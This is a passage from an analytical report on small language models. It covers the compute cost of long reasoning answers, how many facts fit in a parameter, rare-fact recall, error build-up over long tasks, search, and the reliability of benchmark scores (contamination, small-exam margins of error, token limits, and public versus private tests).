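| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 97.1 |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3 | 95.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 80.6 |

On the first three tests, claim checking removes about half or more of the remaining errors, but on IMO-AnswerBench it removes less than a fifth. The baseline is a single attempt, so some of the gain may come just from having 32 solutions to vote on. The model has to write all 32 before it can check anything, so the method takes more than 32 times as much compute as one answer.

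### What long answers cost

A 3B model that writes 100,000 tokens uses almost as much computation as a model with 32B active parameters, such as Kimi K2.5, uses to write 10,000. The first performs 6.0 × 10¹⁴ operations and the second 6.4 × 10¹⁴, by the formula 2 × active parameters × tokens. The small model's advantage is that it fits on a phone, while Kimi's trillion parameters would take up 500 GB even at 4 bits.

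The formula makes the small model look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out attention, which takes more work as the text gets longer. MiniCPM5-2B has 42 layers, each with 16 attention heads that work with 128 numbers apiece, so a token with n tokens before it needs roughly another 4 × 42 × 16 × 128 × n operations. Over a 100,000-token answer, attention needs on average more than three times as many operations per token as the formula counts.

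Answers this long are normal in current tests. Artificial Analysis measured an average of 84,000 tokens per Intelligence Index task for MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B in December 2026, and 99,000 for K2 Horizon 7B. By the simple formula, K2 Horizon needs about three times as much computation per task, because it uses all 7 billion of its parameters for every token. MiniCPM took 10.2 minutes per task on OpenBMB's own servers. On an iPhone, where it reaches 52 tokens a second, the same output would take 27 minutes.

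Writing more tokens does not always produce better answers. ifeng reported that on the version of the index in use in September, MiniCPM5-2B and LFM2.5-2.6B both wrote about 21,000 tokens per task and Granite 4.2 3B wrote about 19,000. MiniCPM5-2B scored 23, LFM2.5-2.6B scored 11 and Granite 4.2 3B scored 14. The tasks have since changed, so these token counts are not comparable with those from December.

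### When more thinking stops helping

In the plain GRPO run for MiniCPM5-2B, answers to AIME problems averaged about 30,000 tokens during the first 100 steps and grew to about 50,000 by step 200, but accuracy stopped improving after step 150. The share of answers that hit the 128,000-token limit rose from about 1% to between 6% and 8%, and more of them repeated themselves. Training with a critic later raised the same model's accuracy further, so the plateau came from the training method, not from a limit on what 2 billion parameters can do.

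Forcing a model to reflect doesn't work either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the trained 4B model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per answer, usually before checking something, while the base model rarely used the word. When the researchers inserted "Wait" at predetermined kinds of places in the base model's answers, pass@1 fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. In another version of the experiment, all 282 answers with six or more forced insertions were wrong. A pause helps if there is reason to doubt the last step, and the model seems to learn when to pause from training on its own successes and failures.

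## Which abilities still depend on size?

The number of facts a model can store grows with its parameter count, and longer thinking cannot supply a fact the model never stored. Search can replace many stored facts if the model uses it when needed. Small models also tend to go wrong sooner in long tasks, though better training and written reasoning can make up for much of that.

### How many facts fit in a parameter?

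Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a network can store by training it on biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer from fixed lists. A random choice among n options contains log₂ n bits of information, so the five facts about one person come to

log₂ 67,200 + log₂ 200 + log₂ 300 + log₂ 100 + log₂ 263 ≈ 47 bits

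Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers of many sizes from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million people. A program kept rewording and reordering the biographies, so a model could not succeed by memorising one text word for word. They calculated the fewest bits each model could have stored from its accuracy.

The networks could store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, whatever their size and shape. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore learn the facts about roughly 4 million people. To reach this limit, each fact had to appear about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

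At 2 bits per parameter, the most a 3B model can hold is

3 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 750 MB

At 2 bits per parameter, a 7B model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. A 3B model could hold 6 billion. The number of bits per parameter is not settled. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6, which would raise the 3B model's limit to 10.8 billion bits, or 1.35 GB.

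Real models probably store much less than this, because most web text contains few useful facts. When seven out of eight training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text cut the loss to a factor of two. Careful preparation of the training data can therefore help a small model store more facts without making it bigger.

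Allen-Zhu and Li also tested quantization and mixture-of-experts designs. Storing parameters in 8 bits lost nothing, but 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than a dense model with the same total, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token. These ratios give the following rough limits:

| Model | Memory | Facts at most |
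|---|---|---|
| 3B dense, 4 bits | 1.5 GB | 260 MB |
| 3B dense, 8 bits | 3 GB | 750 MB |
| 6B dense, 4 bits | 3 GB | 525 MB |
| 15B mixture-of-experts, 8 bits | 15 GB | 2.9 GB |

By this estimate, a 3B model at 8 bits can store more facts than a 6B model at 4 bits, which takes up the same memory. But the 4-bit figure comes from one quantization method and from networks that already stored as many facts as they could. Released models may store fewer facts than they have capacity for, which would explain why their scores on knowledge tests usually fall only a little at 4 bits.

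### Rare facts in released models

Bojie Li looked for the same dependence on size in models that people use. The test started with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, and 1,311 remained after a check for ambiguous names. Many ask for the founding year of a little-known institution, or for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Li left out questions whose answers a model could work out.

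Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Li's fitted line gives a score of about 32% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 72% for one trillion. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, and active parameters explained 41%. This fits the laboratory result that experts store facts even when they are idle.

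Newer models of the same size knew hardly any more than older ones. Li compared 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found a gain of 0.13 points a month at fixed size, too small to distinguish from zero. If the densing law's doubling every 3.5 months applied to these facts, the gain would have been 1.29 points a month. Li made the same calculation for published scores on four other tests:

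| Test | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.03 points |
| Li's rare facts | 0.1 points |
| MMLU | 0.6 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 2.0 points |

The way Li chose the questions exaggerates the role of size. Li used six models of increasing size, starting at 0.5B, to sort the questions into levels, and dropped the 15% or so that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one missed, so the remaining questions were bound to favour larger models. SimpleQA had no such selection and shows the same flat trend, though only ten of the models had published scores on it. The SimpleQA results also agree with the controlled experiments, so it is still likely that recalling rare facts depends on parameter count.

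Reasoning improved factual recall only slightly, by an average of 2.3 points across the 30 models Li tested with and without it. The gain was largest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the most obscure ones, so reasoning probably helps a model recall facts it has stored but cannot give it new ones.

### Knowing more or guessing less

A model can also do better on a factual test by admitting that it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed a test at Artificial Analysis that separates the two. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have no search tools, and their instructions are to answer only when they are confident. The main score is

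index = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

so declining to answer costs nothing and a wrong answer cancels a right one. The paper also reports the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Together with accuracy, it shows how different models reach similar scores:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
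| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 knew less than half as many answers as GPT-5 but had the better index because it guessed much less.

In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45 on Artificial Analysis's index. GPT-5 scored −10 at the medium and low effort settings, which the two models had matched on the Intelligence Index. Size also mattered within the Qwen3.5 family. The 397B model scored −30, 12 points above the 27B model, but led it by only 3 points on the Intelligence Index.

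Some of that gap must come from missing knowledge. Qwen3.5 27B's index of −42 means its wrong answers exceeded its right ones by 42 percentage points. The two cannot total more than 100%, so it got at most 29% right. By the same calculation, Gemma 4 31B got at most 27.5% right. GPT-5 at high effort got 39% right.

By December, a much smaller model, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, had a far better score. Artificial Analysis gave it an index of −2, ahead of Qwen3.8 27B at −6 and K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B at −11, and called knowledge a relative strength. But a model that declined every question would score 0, and an index of −2 could mean 45% right and 47% wrong, or 15% right and 17% wrong. A model of this size is much more likely to have a result like the second.

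The same reasoning applies to the improvement from Qwen3.5 27B to Qwen3.8 27B. If both answered 20% of the questions correctly, the share answered wrongly fell from 62% to 26%. Since recall at a fixed size has hardly improved over time, most of the 36-point rise in score probably came from less guessing, which benefits users even if the newer model recalls no more facts.

### The Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis

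VibeThinker-3B comes close to Gemini 3 Pro in competition mathematics but scores 70.2% on GPQA Diamond, where Gemini 3 Pro scores 91.9%. Having VibeThinker-3B check its own claims raises its score only to 72.9%. Xu and colleagues explain the contrast with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, which holds that abilities differ in how they depend on parameters as well as in how many they need.

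According to the hypothesis, reasoning with checkable answers is "compressible into compact reasoning cores" because it reuses a few operations, such as search, error correction and combining steps. Open-domain knowledge and general-purpose competence "require broad parameter coverage over facts ...". If this is right, a well-trained small model can match a large one in mathematics and programming, but better training will not close the gap in broad knowledge.

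Results on rare facts are stronger evidence than GPQA scores that knowledge depends on model size. GPQA scores at a fixed size have risen by about 2 points a month, so much of what the test measures must be reasoning or familiarity with the material, which training can improve. Model size explains only 52% of the variation in GPQA scores, compared with 90% for SimpleQA. Qwen3.5 4B also scores higher on GPQA than both VibeThinker-3B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which scores 71.5%. VibeThinker was built on a base model for programming, so its training data may explain part of its deficit.

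The Qwen3.5 family offers a further test, because its models belong to the same generation and differ a hundredfold in size:

| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 397B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 70.2 | 76.2 | 88.4 | 91.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3 | 73.8 | 94.8 | 97.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 48.7 | 80.9 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | 62.0 | 83.6 | 87.4 |

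Science appears to depend more on size than mathematics does, although comparing the two Qwen models alone would suggest the opposite. The small Qwen model is 12 points behind the large one on GPQA and 32 points behind on IMO-AnswerBench. VibeThinker, which is smaller still, is within 5 points of the large Qwen model on IMO-AnswerBench, so training can close most of the gap in mathematics. On GPQA, VibeThinker remains 18 points behind, even though its reinforcement learning included a science stage.

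Small models may do well on these tasks because developers can train them more effectively there, rather than because the tasks need fewer parameters. Reinforcement learning needs answers that a program can check, and Xu and colleagues use the same property to define the kind of reasoning that compresses. VibeThinker's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, fits this explanation. It scores 74.5%, compared with 70.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, and a program can check whether a model has followed the instructions, even though following instructions sounds like a general ability.

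The hypothesis also doesn't specify how many parameters the reasoning core needs. If a 1B model failed where VibeThinker-3B succeeds, one could say that the core needs between 1 and 3 billion. So far the hypothesis is a useful description of which gaps training has closed, but it is too vague to predict which ones training will close next.

### One recipe at five sizes

Most comparisons between small and large models also reflect differences in data and training. In November 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research lab, released a family of base models that removes many of these differences. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models, from 275M to 2.7B parameters, with the same design and three training stages. None was trained to match another model's output probabilities, unlike the small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models, whose scores partly reflect the models they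 were trained to match.

Average scores on a set of multiple-choice, reading, mathematics and programming tests rose from 27.4 for the smallest model (275M parameters) to 56.5 for the largest (2.7B). The increase was steady enough that a line Ai2 fitted to the four smaller models, with size on a logarithmic scale, predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. Even the smallest model solved some mathematics and programming problems and scored well above chance on multiple-choice questions, so these abilities had no obvious size threshold in this range.

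The larger models were also trained on more text. The Korean-language overview *Olmicro* (2026) reports that Ai2 used 2,000 tokens for each parameter outside the embeddings, so the first stage of training grew from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model to 5.07 trillion for the largest. The largest model had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest and took an estimated 100 times as much computation to train. The 29-point gain therefore reflects the combined effect of size and data.

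Ai2 also published 1,707 versions saved during training, so researchers could compare models of different sizes after the same number of tokens. The comparison would not be quite fair to a large model saved partway through, because it would have missed the smaller and smaller steps that training takes towards the end of each stage, which usually improve a model.

Training recipes can affect scores more than size does. After experimental training in reasoning, Ai2's Olmicro 2.7B scored 35% on AIME 2026. Weibo's VibeThinker-3B is only slightly larger and scores 94.3%. Weibo started from a different base model and used data from strong teacher models, while Ai2 mainly wanted to show that its models respond to such training.

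### Errors add up in long tasks

A model that has all the facts it needs can still slip somewhere in a long task. If every step must be right, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, where p is the accuracy of a single step. It falls to one half at a length of

H = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

| Each step right | All 100 steps right | Steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
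| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

A short test would show hardly any difference between 99% and 99.9%, but the second model can complete tasks ten times as long.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether larger models can complete longer tasks that require neither knowledge nor planning. The prompt listed five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and give the new total without writing any intermediate steps.

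In tests of Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B and Gemma 3 models from 4B to 27B, all but the two 4B models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. Combining several parallel answers from one model did not give the same benefit as using a bigger model. Even Qwen3 32B, the best of them, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would give that result, but the model started out nearly perfect, so it must have become less reliable in later turns.

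Accuracy fell in later turns partly because of the model's own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier turns with histories containing a chosen share of errors, and found that more errors made the next answer less likely to be right. Larger models without written reasoning were no less affected. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text also reduced accuracy.

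Written reasoning helped much more than size. Without it, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, could not reliably do even four of these additions in a single turn. R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from V3, could do more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432, and GPT-5 could do over 2,100. Earlier errors also did not make the reasoning models less accurate.

These results suggest that size matters for more than storing facts. Sinha and colleagues report that larger models also stayed reliable for more steps when they could write out their reasoning. But Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the larger ones, so the models differ in more than size. VibeThinker-3B's mathematics scores show that a small model can carry out long chains of reasoning after enough training on them. Reliability over many steps therefore seems to depend less strictly on size than storing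 facts does.

### Small models as agents

Errors add up in the same way when a model works as an agent, for example when it repairs software or searches a company's files. Training has already made medium-sized models much better at such tasks. In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of agent tasks, compared with 46 for GPT-5 at medium effort. Gemma 4 31B solved 36% of Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks, while GPT-5 at low effort solved 27%. But the same Qwen and Gemma models trailed GPT-5 by more than 30 points on AA-Omniscience.

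Models that fit on a phone are much weaker than frontier models. On the current Intelligence Index, which includes long practical tasks, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B scores 11 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58. The index is not a simple success rate, but a small difference in accuracy per step could lead to a gap this large. On a 50-step task where every step must be right, a model that gets 98.9% of steps right succeeds 58% of the time, while one that gets 95.7% right succeeds 11% of the time.

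Agents also have to keep a lot of text in view, and small models can now accept long texts. Artificial Analysis lists context windows (the most text a model can accept) of 524,000 tokens for K2 Horizon 3.7B, 262,000 for LFM3-1.7B and 131,000 for MiniCPM5-2B. A long window doesn't guarantee that the model uses the text well, and memory may run out before the window is full. MiniCPM5-2B needs 42 KiB of working memory per token, or about 2.8 GB for 64,000 tokens.

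Newer designs need less memory. In the Olmicro models, four out of five layers compress the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, and only the fifth stores results for every token. According to the overview, the 2.7B model needs about 1.7 GB for a text of that length. This makes long texts more practical on a phone, but the summary can lose details that an agent will need later.

### Looking facts up

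A model with a search tool does not have to store every fact. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or roughly 27 GB of plain text at six bytes a word. A 3B model can hold far less than that in its parameters, but a phone can keep the text in storage and load only the page the model needs.

The pruning experiments by Jin and colleagues suggest that using a fact from the prompt also takes less capacity than remembering it. Bojie Li cites work by Mallen and others in which models failed to remember less popular facts but could answer after retrieving them. Search is therefore a good way for small models to handle rare facts, where they are weakest.

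How much search helps depends on whether the model searches when it needs to. Suppose a model searches only when it would otherwise decline to answer, and the search gives the right answer 90% of the time. With the AA-Omniscience figures above, Claude Haiku 4.5 would go from 16% right to about 72%, and GPT-5 from 39% to about 50%. Haiku would end up well ahead despite its lower score without search, because GPT-5 guessed the answers to most of the questions it could have looked up. A developer can avoid this problem by making the model search every time, but answers will be slower and the model will have more text to process.

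Stored knowledge still makes searching easier. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand the context of a question, including any acronyms, before it can search efficiently. Hard questions also tend to need several facts. If an answer depends on four facts and each search succeeds 90% of the time, a model that has stored none of them finds all four in 66% of cases. A model that has already stored two only has to find the other two, which it does in 81% of cases.

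## How far can small models' benchmark scores be trusted?

Small models can solve many competition problems written after their release, so much of their progress in mathematics is real. Their exact scores are less reliable because some models have memorised parts of older tests, a 30-question exam has a margin of error of several points, and labs often compare scores measured under different conditions. These problems matter most for claims that a small model matches a particular large one.

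### Detecting contamination

Old exam questions easily get into training data because people discuss them widely online. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) uses 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026, and 53 of them overlap with the training data of DAPO, an open-source reinforcement-learning system. Removing these and two others that overlap with the validation data leaves only 6 of the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023, but all 60 from 2024 and 2025.

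A lab that has the training data can search it for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the test. Weibo filtered VibeThinker-3B's training data this way. The search finds copies but can miss rewordings. "Tom buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and breaks 3" and "Three eggs broke after Tom brought home four half-dozen boxes" describe the same problem but share no two consecutive words.

Outsiders usually lack the training data, so they look for signs that a model has memorised answers, such as a correct answer that comes too quickly. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet at low effort correctly answered two AIME 2025 problems in about 10 tokens each, too few to include any hidden reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 exam. Frontier models can evidently benefit from memorisation too, so contamination doesn't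 always favour the small model in a comparison.

### New versions of old tests

A more direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers produced GSM1k, about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty, without help from language models. Accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points. Several families of open models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while frontier models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But these models had also learned to solve such problems. Microsoft's 2.7B Phi-2, for example, showed a clear drop but still solved about half of the new ones.

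Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) changed the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K questions to make 50 versions of each. Gemma 2 9B scored 87% on the originals and 79% on the new versions, while GPT-4o scored 95% on both. Llama 3 8B's score also barely changed, so size was not the only factor. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that some of the fruit in a problem was smaller than average, lowered scores more, by about 65 points for one small model and 17.5 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Memorisation cannot fully explain these drops, because the models also failed to recognise which information mattered.

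Those results are from 2024, before small models learned to write long reasoning traces. The AIME now provides a similar test every year. The 2026 exam took place in February 2026, after the release of the six small models below, so none of them can have trained on it. They could have trained on the 2025 exam. The scores come from the tables of Xu and colleagues:

| Model, released in 2025 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
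|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 36.7 | 41.0 |
| Hunyuan 4B | 66.5 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking 2507 | 81.3 | 79.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| MiMo 7B RL | 70.2 | 76.0 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron 7B | 78.2 | 80.2 |
| Average | 66.8 | 67.2 |

On average, the models' scores didn't fall between the 2025 and 2026 exams. Hunyuan lost 9 points, which is fewer than three questions. If the 2026 exam was slightly easier, that could hide a small effect of memorization, but memorization cannot account for most of what these models scored in 2025. This is good evidence that they really can solve competition problems.

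### Qwen and the MATH benchmark

Qwen2.5, a widely used family of models, has memorised much of an older test, MATH-500. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math 7B the first 60% of each question. It completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, despite having seen only part of each one. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a test made after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero.

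This matters because many small models start from Qwen2.5. DeepSeek used Qwen2.5-Math for its distilled 1.5B and 7B models, and Weibo used it for VibeThinker-1.5B. VibeThinker-3B starts from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. According to Alibaba's technical report, the Coder models' training text included the mathematics collected for Qwen2.5-Math, so the 3B base model was probably trained on many MATH questions too.

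MATH-500 is a poor test of any model built on Qwen2.5, because Qwen2.5 may have been trained on the benchmark's questions. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in 2024, so its training data cannot include the AIME exams of 2025 and 2026, and a high score on those exams needs another explanation. Later training could still introduce the questions, though, and a new exam can contain old ones. The researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos found that close versions of a few AIME 2025 problems were online before the exam.

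### Random rewards

Qwen's familiarity with such problems can also make a useless training method look good. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by about 21 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by about 24, and rewarding right answers by about 29. The random rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models.

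A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the training can only have brought out something the model already had. Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability may move in one update, which they argue tends to strengthen behavior that was already likely. Qwen2.5-Math often writes a small program as part of its reasoning, without running it, and its answers are better when it writes one. Training raised the share of answers with such programs from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were useless.

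Wu and colleagues thought memorisation was the main reason. They generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and only correct rewards led to steady improvement on them. This supports their explanation, although a useful habit and memorised questions could both have contributed to the MATH-500 results.

Reinforcement learning may still help small models despite this result. Weibo's first base model solved under 7% of AIME 2024 problems, and random rewards could hardly have turned it into one that solved 74% of the 2025 exam. But a gain on a Qwen model alone is weak evidence for the particular method that produced it. Researchers can test the method by repeating the experiment on an unrelated base model and comparing the gain with that from random rewards.

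### The margin of error on 30 questions

Even a perfectly clean exam gives only a rough measure of ability if it is short. If a model has a true success rate p on problems of a certain kind, and the exam contains n of them chosen at random, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on a 30-question exam has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, so it could easily score about 85% on one exam and about 95% on the next.

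Labs usually average over many attempts, which removes the luck of individual attempts but not the luck of which questions the exam contains. How much this helps depends on how consistent the model is. In each row below, a model has an average success rate of 90%:

| How the model does on the 30 questions | Standard error, one attempt | Standard error, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves 27, never solves 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
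| Always solves 24, solves 6 half the time | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Solves every question 90% of the time | 5.5 | 0.7 |

The first model will get the same score every time it takes the exam, but another set of 30 problems might include one it can't solve, or five. Real models are probably closest to the middle row. Weibo averaged VibeThinker-3B's AIME scores over 64 attempts, so its 94.3% precisely measures how the model does on those 30 questions, but much less precisely how well it does competition mathematics.

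Two models that take the same exam face the same easy and hard questions, so the difference between their scores is somewhat more reliable than either score alone. Strong models are still hard to separate. If errors are independent, distinguishing a model that scores 90% from one that scores 95% with reasonable confidence takes about 220 questions, which is more than seven years of AIME exams. VibeThinker's one-point lead over Kimi K2.5 on AIME 2026 amounts to less than a third of a question.

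*LOCKS* (2026) provides an example of such noise. It describes a method that saves computation on long texts by letting a model attend to only some of the earlier tokens. Qwen3 4B scored 59.2% on AIME 2026, averaged over four attempts, with all the tokens available, and 65.8% when one version of the method limited it to 2,048 tokens at a time. Ignoring most of the text can hardly make a model that much better at mathematics, so most of the difference is probably chance.

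IMO-AnswerBench is more informative because it has 400 questions, which gives VibeThinker-3B's score of 76.4% a standard error of about 2 points. The model's 28-point lead over Qwen3.5 4B is far too large to be chance, but its 0.8-point lead over GPT-OSS 120B could easily be due to chance.

### Test conditions

Small differences in how labs run a test can also exaggerate or hide progress. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published reasoning models with the same software and settings. Changing only the random seed, which affects which tokens the model picks, made scores on small mathematics tests vary with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Prompts, sampling settings and even hardware changed the scores too. Most gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller than the models' developers had reported,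 and many were too small to distinguish from noise. Gains from training on reasoning traces held up better, including on newer questions.

Those tests covered the methods of early 2025. JustRL's later gain of 30 points on AIME 2024 is too large to explain this way, but a gain of 3 points from a single run is very weak evidence of improvement.

The token limit can even reverse a ranking. *Budget Internalization* (2026) compares Qwen3.5 4B before and after reinforcement learning in which answers could not exceed about 4,000 tokens. Accuracy, in percent, depended on how many tokens the model could write during the test:

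| Qwen3.5 4B | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1 | 8 | 39 | 78 |
| After this training | 36 | 44 | 48 | 48 |

With a limit of 4,000 tokens, most of the model's ability seems to come from the training. With a limit of 64,000, the training seems to lower the model's score by 30 points. Both comparisons are correct, but a single score without its token limit would mislead anyone choosing between the two versions.

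Large models' scores can vary just as much with the token limit. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6 Plus scored 10% on AIME problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 57% with 32,000. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93% with either limit because it needed only about 8,300 tokens on average. Weibo's tables list 95.3% for Qwen3.6 Plus on AIME 2026, presumably from a test with a much higher limit.

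### Public and private tests

Developers can also tune a model to a public test without training on any of its questions. They can choose training problems that resemble those questions, or test many versions of the model and release the one with the highest score. If ten versions are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the one with the highest score will look about 4.6 points better than it is, on average. Epoch AI considers small open models more likely than others to have been tuned in these ways.

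Private tests are harder to train for because developers can't see the questions. A 2026 comparison found that open-weight models recently lagged closed ones by 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. It measured the lag as the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross a score threshold, with thresholds usually set at every 5%. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The lags on both public and private tests were shortest around the release of R1 and have grown since.

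The most obvious explanation is that public scores flatter open-weight models, but the data cannot settle it, for several reasons:

- The private tests cover different abilities. All three benchmarks in the comparison's "reasoning" category were private, so open-weight models may simply be weaker at what those tests measure.
- Some of the private tests were not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, which could have raised its scores and lengthened the apparent lag.
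- Testers often run open-weight models through outside companies, and faulty set-ups there can lower scores.
- Few benchmarks test every model. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the judgements about whether a missing model would have changed a lag, and the people running the comparison overruled some of them.

The comparison also covers open-weight models of any size, so it does not measure how much public tests overstate the ability of small ones. Epoch AI found that models that fit on one gaming card lagged the frontier by an average of 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond and 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, but 12.4 on LM Arena, where users ask their own questions and vote for the better of two answers. Those votes reward style as well as reasoning. Still, the longer lag is consistent with the private benchmark results, and a buyer would be wise to assume that a small model's real lag is several months longer than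 its public test scores suggest.

### VibeThinker-3B

VibeThinker-3B is the most important test case because no other model of its size has come so close to the frontier on competition problems. Its weights are public, so anyone with a graphics card can rerun the tests, but independent replications of its main scores are hard to find. Weibo's own measurements were fairly careful, with 64 attempts per problem on most mathematics tests. The comparison with rivals is weaker because, as Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, the rivals' scores come from their developers' reports and public leaderboards, not from one shared set-up. Epoch AI found that developers' scores tend to be slightly higher than those of outside testers, so the scores for both VibeThinker and its rivals may be slightly too high. Token limits may also differ, since Weibo let VibeThinker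 write up to its maximum length.

AIME 2026 took place four months before Weibo's report of June 15, so its questions could have reached the data used in the model's later training. Weibo removed samples that shared n-grams with the tests, but it also rewrote existing problems into new ones, and a reworded test question could have passed the filter. Weibo says on Hugging Face that its data came from public datasets. Outsiders cannot check the data for test questions, because Weibo has not released the final collection or its reinforcement-learning code and has set no date for doing so.

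Weibo's best reply is VibeThinker-3B's 96% success rate in the LeetCode contests of April and May 2026. *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*, in The Decoder, reports that the contests took place after training ended. If so, the model cannot have memorised the problems and must be able to write correct programs for new ones.

The contests are less useful for ranking models because they had only 32 problems, and a model that fails one of its four attempts at a problem will often fail the others too. Four of VibeThinker's five failures were probably on the same problem, so the standard error of its score is about 3.2 points. Treating the 128 submissions as separate problems, as The Decoder does, would give 1.7 points.

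The rivals' results are also puzzling. GLM-5, a 744B model from the Chinese company Zhipu, is 5 points ahead of VibeThinker on LiveCodeBench but 20 points behind it in the LeetCode contests. In the last contest, 9 of Claude Opus 4.6's 16 submissions passed, compared with all 16 of VibeThinker's. The large models may have had less time to reason, since their results seem to come from LeetCode's public ranking of language models. Or VibeThinker may be unusually well suited to this kind of problem. Without equal settings, the contests cannot show that VibeThinker is a better programmer than Opus.

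They also provide no direct evidence about mathematics, where Weibo makes its strongest claims. The best evidence there is that the results are consistent. VibeThinker scores between 89% and 94% on four competitions, and far above other small models on the 400 questions of IMO-AnswerBench. Contamination would have to affect all five tests to explain this. It is more likely that the model is very good at competition mathematics, though it remains uncertain whether it is level with DeepSeek V3.2 or somewhat behind.

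A broader claim to frontier-level ability would need other evidence. Weibo tested the model only on mathematics, contest programming, science questions and instruction following. Raschka notes that the developers did not train it to use tools or work as a programming agent, so the scores don't show how well it would repair a large piece of software.

### Better evidence

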